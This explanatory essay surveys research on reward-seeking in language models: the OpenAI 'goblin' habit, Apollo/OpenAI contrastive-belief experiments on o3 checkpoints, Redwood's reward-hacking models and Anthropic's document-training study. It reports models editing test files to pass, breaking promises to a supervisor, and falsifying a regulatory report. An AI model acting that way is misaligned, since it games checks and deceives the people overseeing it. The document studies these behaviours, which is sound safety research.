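where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi_0$ the original model and $r$ the reward. Suppose the reward favours answers with some verbal habit by 0.2, whatever the prompt, and $\tau$ is 0.05. Training then multiplies the odds of the habit by $e^4$, or about 55. If an instruction to avoid the habit would have divided the odds by 20 in the original model, the trained model still has odds almost three times as high as the original model had with no instruction at all. Training that also rewarded obedience to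 the instruction would have produced a different result. Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, but the calculation explains how a habit can survive an instruction that the model understands.

OpenAI has linked its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal used in training. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. A style option called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* describes how OpenAI used its coding agent to compare training outputs with and without such words, and found a reward signal that gave higher scores to outputs containing them. The habit had also spread beyond the Nerdy style. OpenAI said that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially if developers reuse the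 model's outputs as training data.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. Mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking once the personality was gone, which did not require new weights. But GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the case shows that withdrawing a reward signal does not undo what a model has already learned from it, but not how long the habit would last in a model that kept training under the corrected reward.

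### A revaluation test for language models

The goblin habit requires no knowledge of the reward that produced it. A model could also act on what it expects a *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers, to reward. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

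One such answer is weak evidence, because a model may also recognise a planted grader as a test and respond to that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models had learned about graders outside the prompt. The researchers took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. In one set, the grader rewards a feature $f$ and another party prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. The other set reverses the two preferences. The measure is the difference in how often the copies then produce the feature:

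$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

$R$ is the rate of the feature, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other party. A positive gap means the model follows the grader rather than the other party.

The procedure closely matches the outcome devaluation experiments with rats:

| Stage | Rats | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | Pressing a lever earns food | Graded tasks earn reward |
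| Revaluation | The food is followed by illness, away from the lever | Documents describe what the grader rewards, without showing how a model behaves |
| Test | The lever is available but gives no food | The model performs tasks without reward or further training |
| Comparison | Aversion to the earned food or to a free one | Grader and another party with opposite preferences, in both directions |

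A model that had stored only responses should show no gap, because nobody has retrained it to write differently. The match is imperfect because the documents change the model's weights and could alter more than its information about graders.

The second party is needed because of a problem in the pilot experiments. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A model that read only about the grader's taste could likewise conclude that users share it. Giving the grader and users opposing preferences rules out this explanation.

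### What the models did

The main experiments used four checkpoints, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The preferences concerned three choices in Python style: list comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program stop. The experiments put the grader in conflict with users, with OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, with an invented European law. The researchers trained 36 versions of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 coding evaluations.

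On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints against all three opponents, and the estimated probability of an increase rounds to 100% for each. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python exercises but uncertain on a set of longer programming exercises, and in one comparison the gap probably shrank.

The researchers then studied honesty instead of coding style. In one task, the model can get the access it needs only by promising a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it cannot finish the work without that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

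| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

For comparisons across tasks, Højmark and colleagues convert rates to log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, because a rate near 0 or 100% can't move much further in that direction. On this scale, the gaps here are about 0.75 and 4.2. The late checkpoint broke its promise at about the same high rate before it read any documents as it did after reading those about a grader that rewards finishing. The opposite set produced the large change. Both sets may also have made honesty more prominent, since both lowered the early checkpoint's rate. A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, produced the same pattern.

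Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, which they had trained to please graders, users and the leadership respectively. On short Python exercises, the measure identified the right party every time. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, possibly because the original model already did.

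Redwood Research, another safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to *reward hack*, or earn a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Both passed coding tests by editing the test files. For the choice between list expressions and loops, the average gap was 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the reward-hacking version. In Kimi K2.5, from another developer, the gap was 2 points in the ordinary version and 15 in the reward-hacking one. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow trick for passing tests would not explain why these models also followed a grader's preferences in Python style.

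### Could something else explain the gap?

The gap might have grown only because the later o3 checkpoint remembered the documents better. All the checkpoints answered direct questions about the documents accurately, but the late one mentioned them more often while working. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on answers whose written reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% against each opponent. But this filter kept no more than 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of the ten evaluations added to the original four, so the check is weaker than the probability suggests. The gap also grew when the researchers compared answers with reasoning of similar length, or used raw percentages instead of log-odds.

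The trend comes from a single training run, and mostly from short tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training and were never released to users. A small gap is also hard to interpret, as it is in human revaluation tests. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model ignores graders or that it failed to recall the documents.

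A model with a large gap would not detect a secret change to its grader. But reading about an edit could change its behaviour before it had received any reward or penalty under the new rule. A false report could have the same effect.

### Documents about a model's own character

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier Anthropic experiment that also used invented documents. One set described a world in which Anthropic's model Claude always exploits flaws in its reward, and the other described a world in which it never does. Neither set contained demonstrations. The researchers trained several models on each set and then gave them tasks with an incentive to cut corners. The table shows two of these models, the largest of an internal series (XL) and a version of Claude Haiku.

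| Model and measure | Before | "Always exploits" documents | "Never exploits" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| XL, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Two smaller models in the series did not fully follow the pattern. One showed no increase after the first set, and the other showed no decrease after the second.

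These documents described how Claude behaves as well as how reward works, so a model could have been imitating the character it read about. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence on beliefs about reward than the later one, whose documents did not describe the model's behaviour.

Hu and colleagues also followed the effects through further training. In a version trained only to format its answers, the first set of documents raised attempts to overwrite a coding test from 0.02% to 0.09%. Training methods closer to those used for released models reduced overwriting to zero or nearly zero. Smaller effects sometimes remained, including a greater tendency to agree with a user's politics, and they were usually larger after reinforcement learning than after training on example answers. In another test, models trained on example answers at first showed little reasoning about reward. When the researchers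 then rewarded hacking in a toy environment, the models previously trained on the first set of documents reasoned about reward much more than the others. Training on example answers had apparently hidden part of the effect without removing it. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary, and the volume of documents was far from natural, at over 90 million words or word fragments in each set.

### Does reward hacking show that models want reward?

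Turner, whose 2022 essay argued that reward is not the optimization target, has replied to critics who think reward hacking proved him wrong. He argues that the term covers two different behaviours. A model that hard-codes the expected answers to a test has found an unintended solution to the task. A model that pursues reward itself would look for whatever produces the highest reward, including changes to the reward mechanism. Turner thinks almost all the reward hacking seen by 2025 was of the first kind. He points to an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged a model to rewrite its own reward function, which it almost never did.

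Turner has also revised part of his 2022 argument, in which he assumed that an agent would have no knowledge of reward early in training, when its main aims form. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Turner now considers the pursuit of reward more likely, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously.

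Højmark and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to favour working out what the grader wants, because this is a good strategy in almost any graded task. Training on many tasks can therefore strengthen it even where no single trick would work. Adding more training tasks may not help, because a model that correctly predicts the grader earns the same reward as a model that does what its developers intend. Christiano made a similar argument in his 2022 reply to Turner, and Højmark and colleagues add measurements from a real training run.

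Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, whether it values approval for its own sake or uses it to get something else. Turner's "reward optimizer" must be willing to give up the task for the reward. The promise experiment cannot distinguish the two, because the model that broke its promise also finished the work. The coding-style experiments come closer, because the choice of quotation marks doesn't affect whether a program runs. Yet a model might treat the grader's taste as part of the task, much as a student follows a teacher's rules for layout. To meet Turner's standard, an experimenter would have to offer a model reward for leaving the task undone and show that it reliably takes the offer without being trained to.
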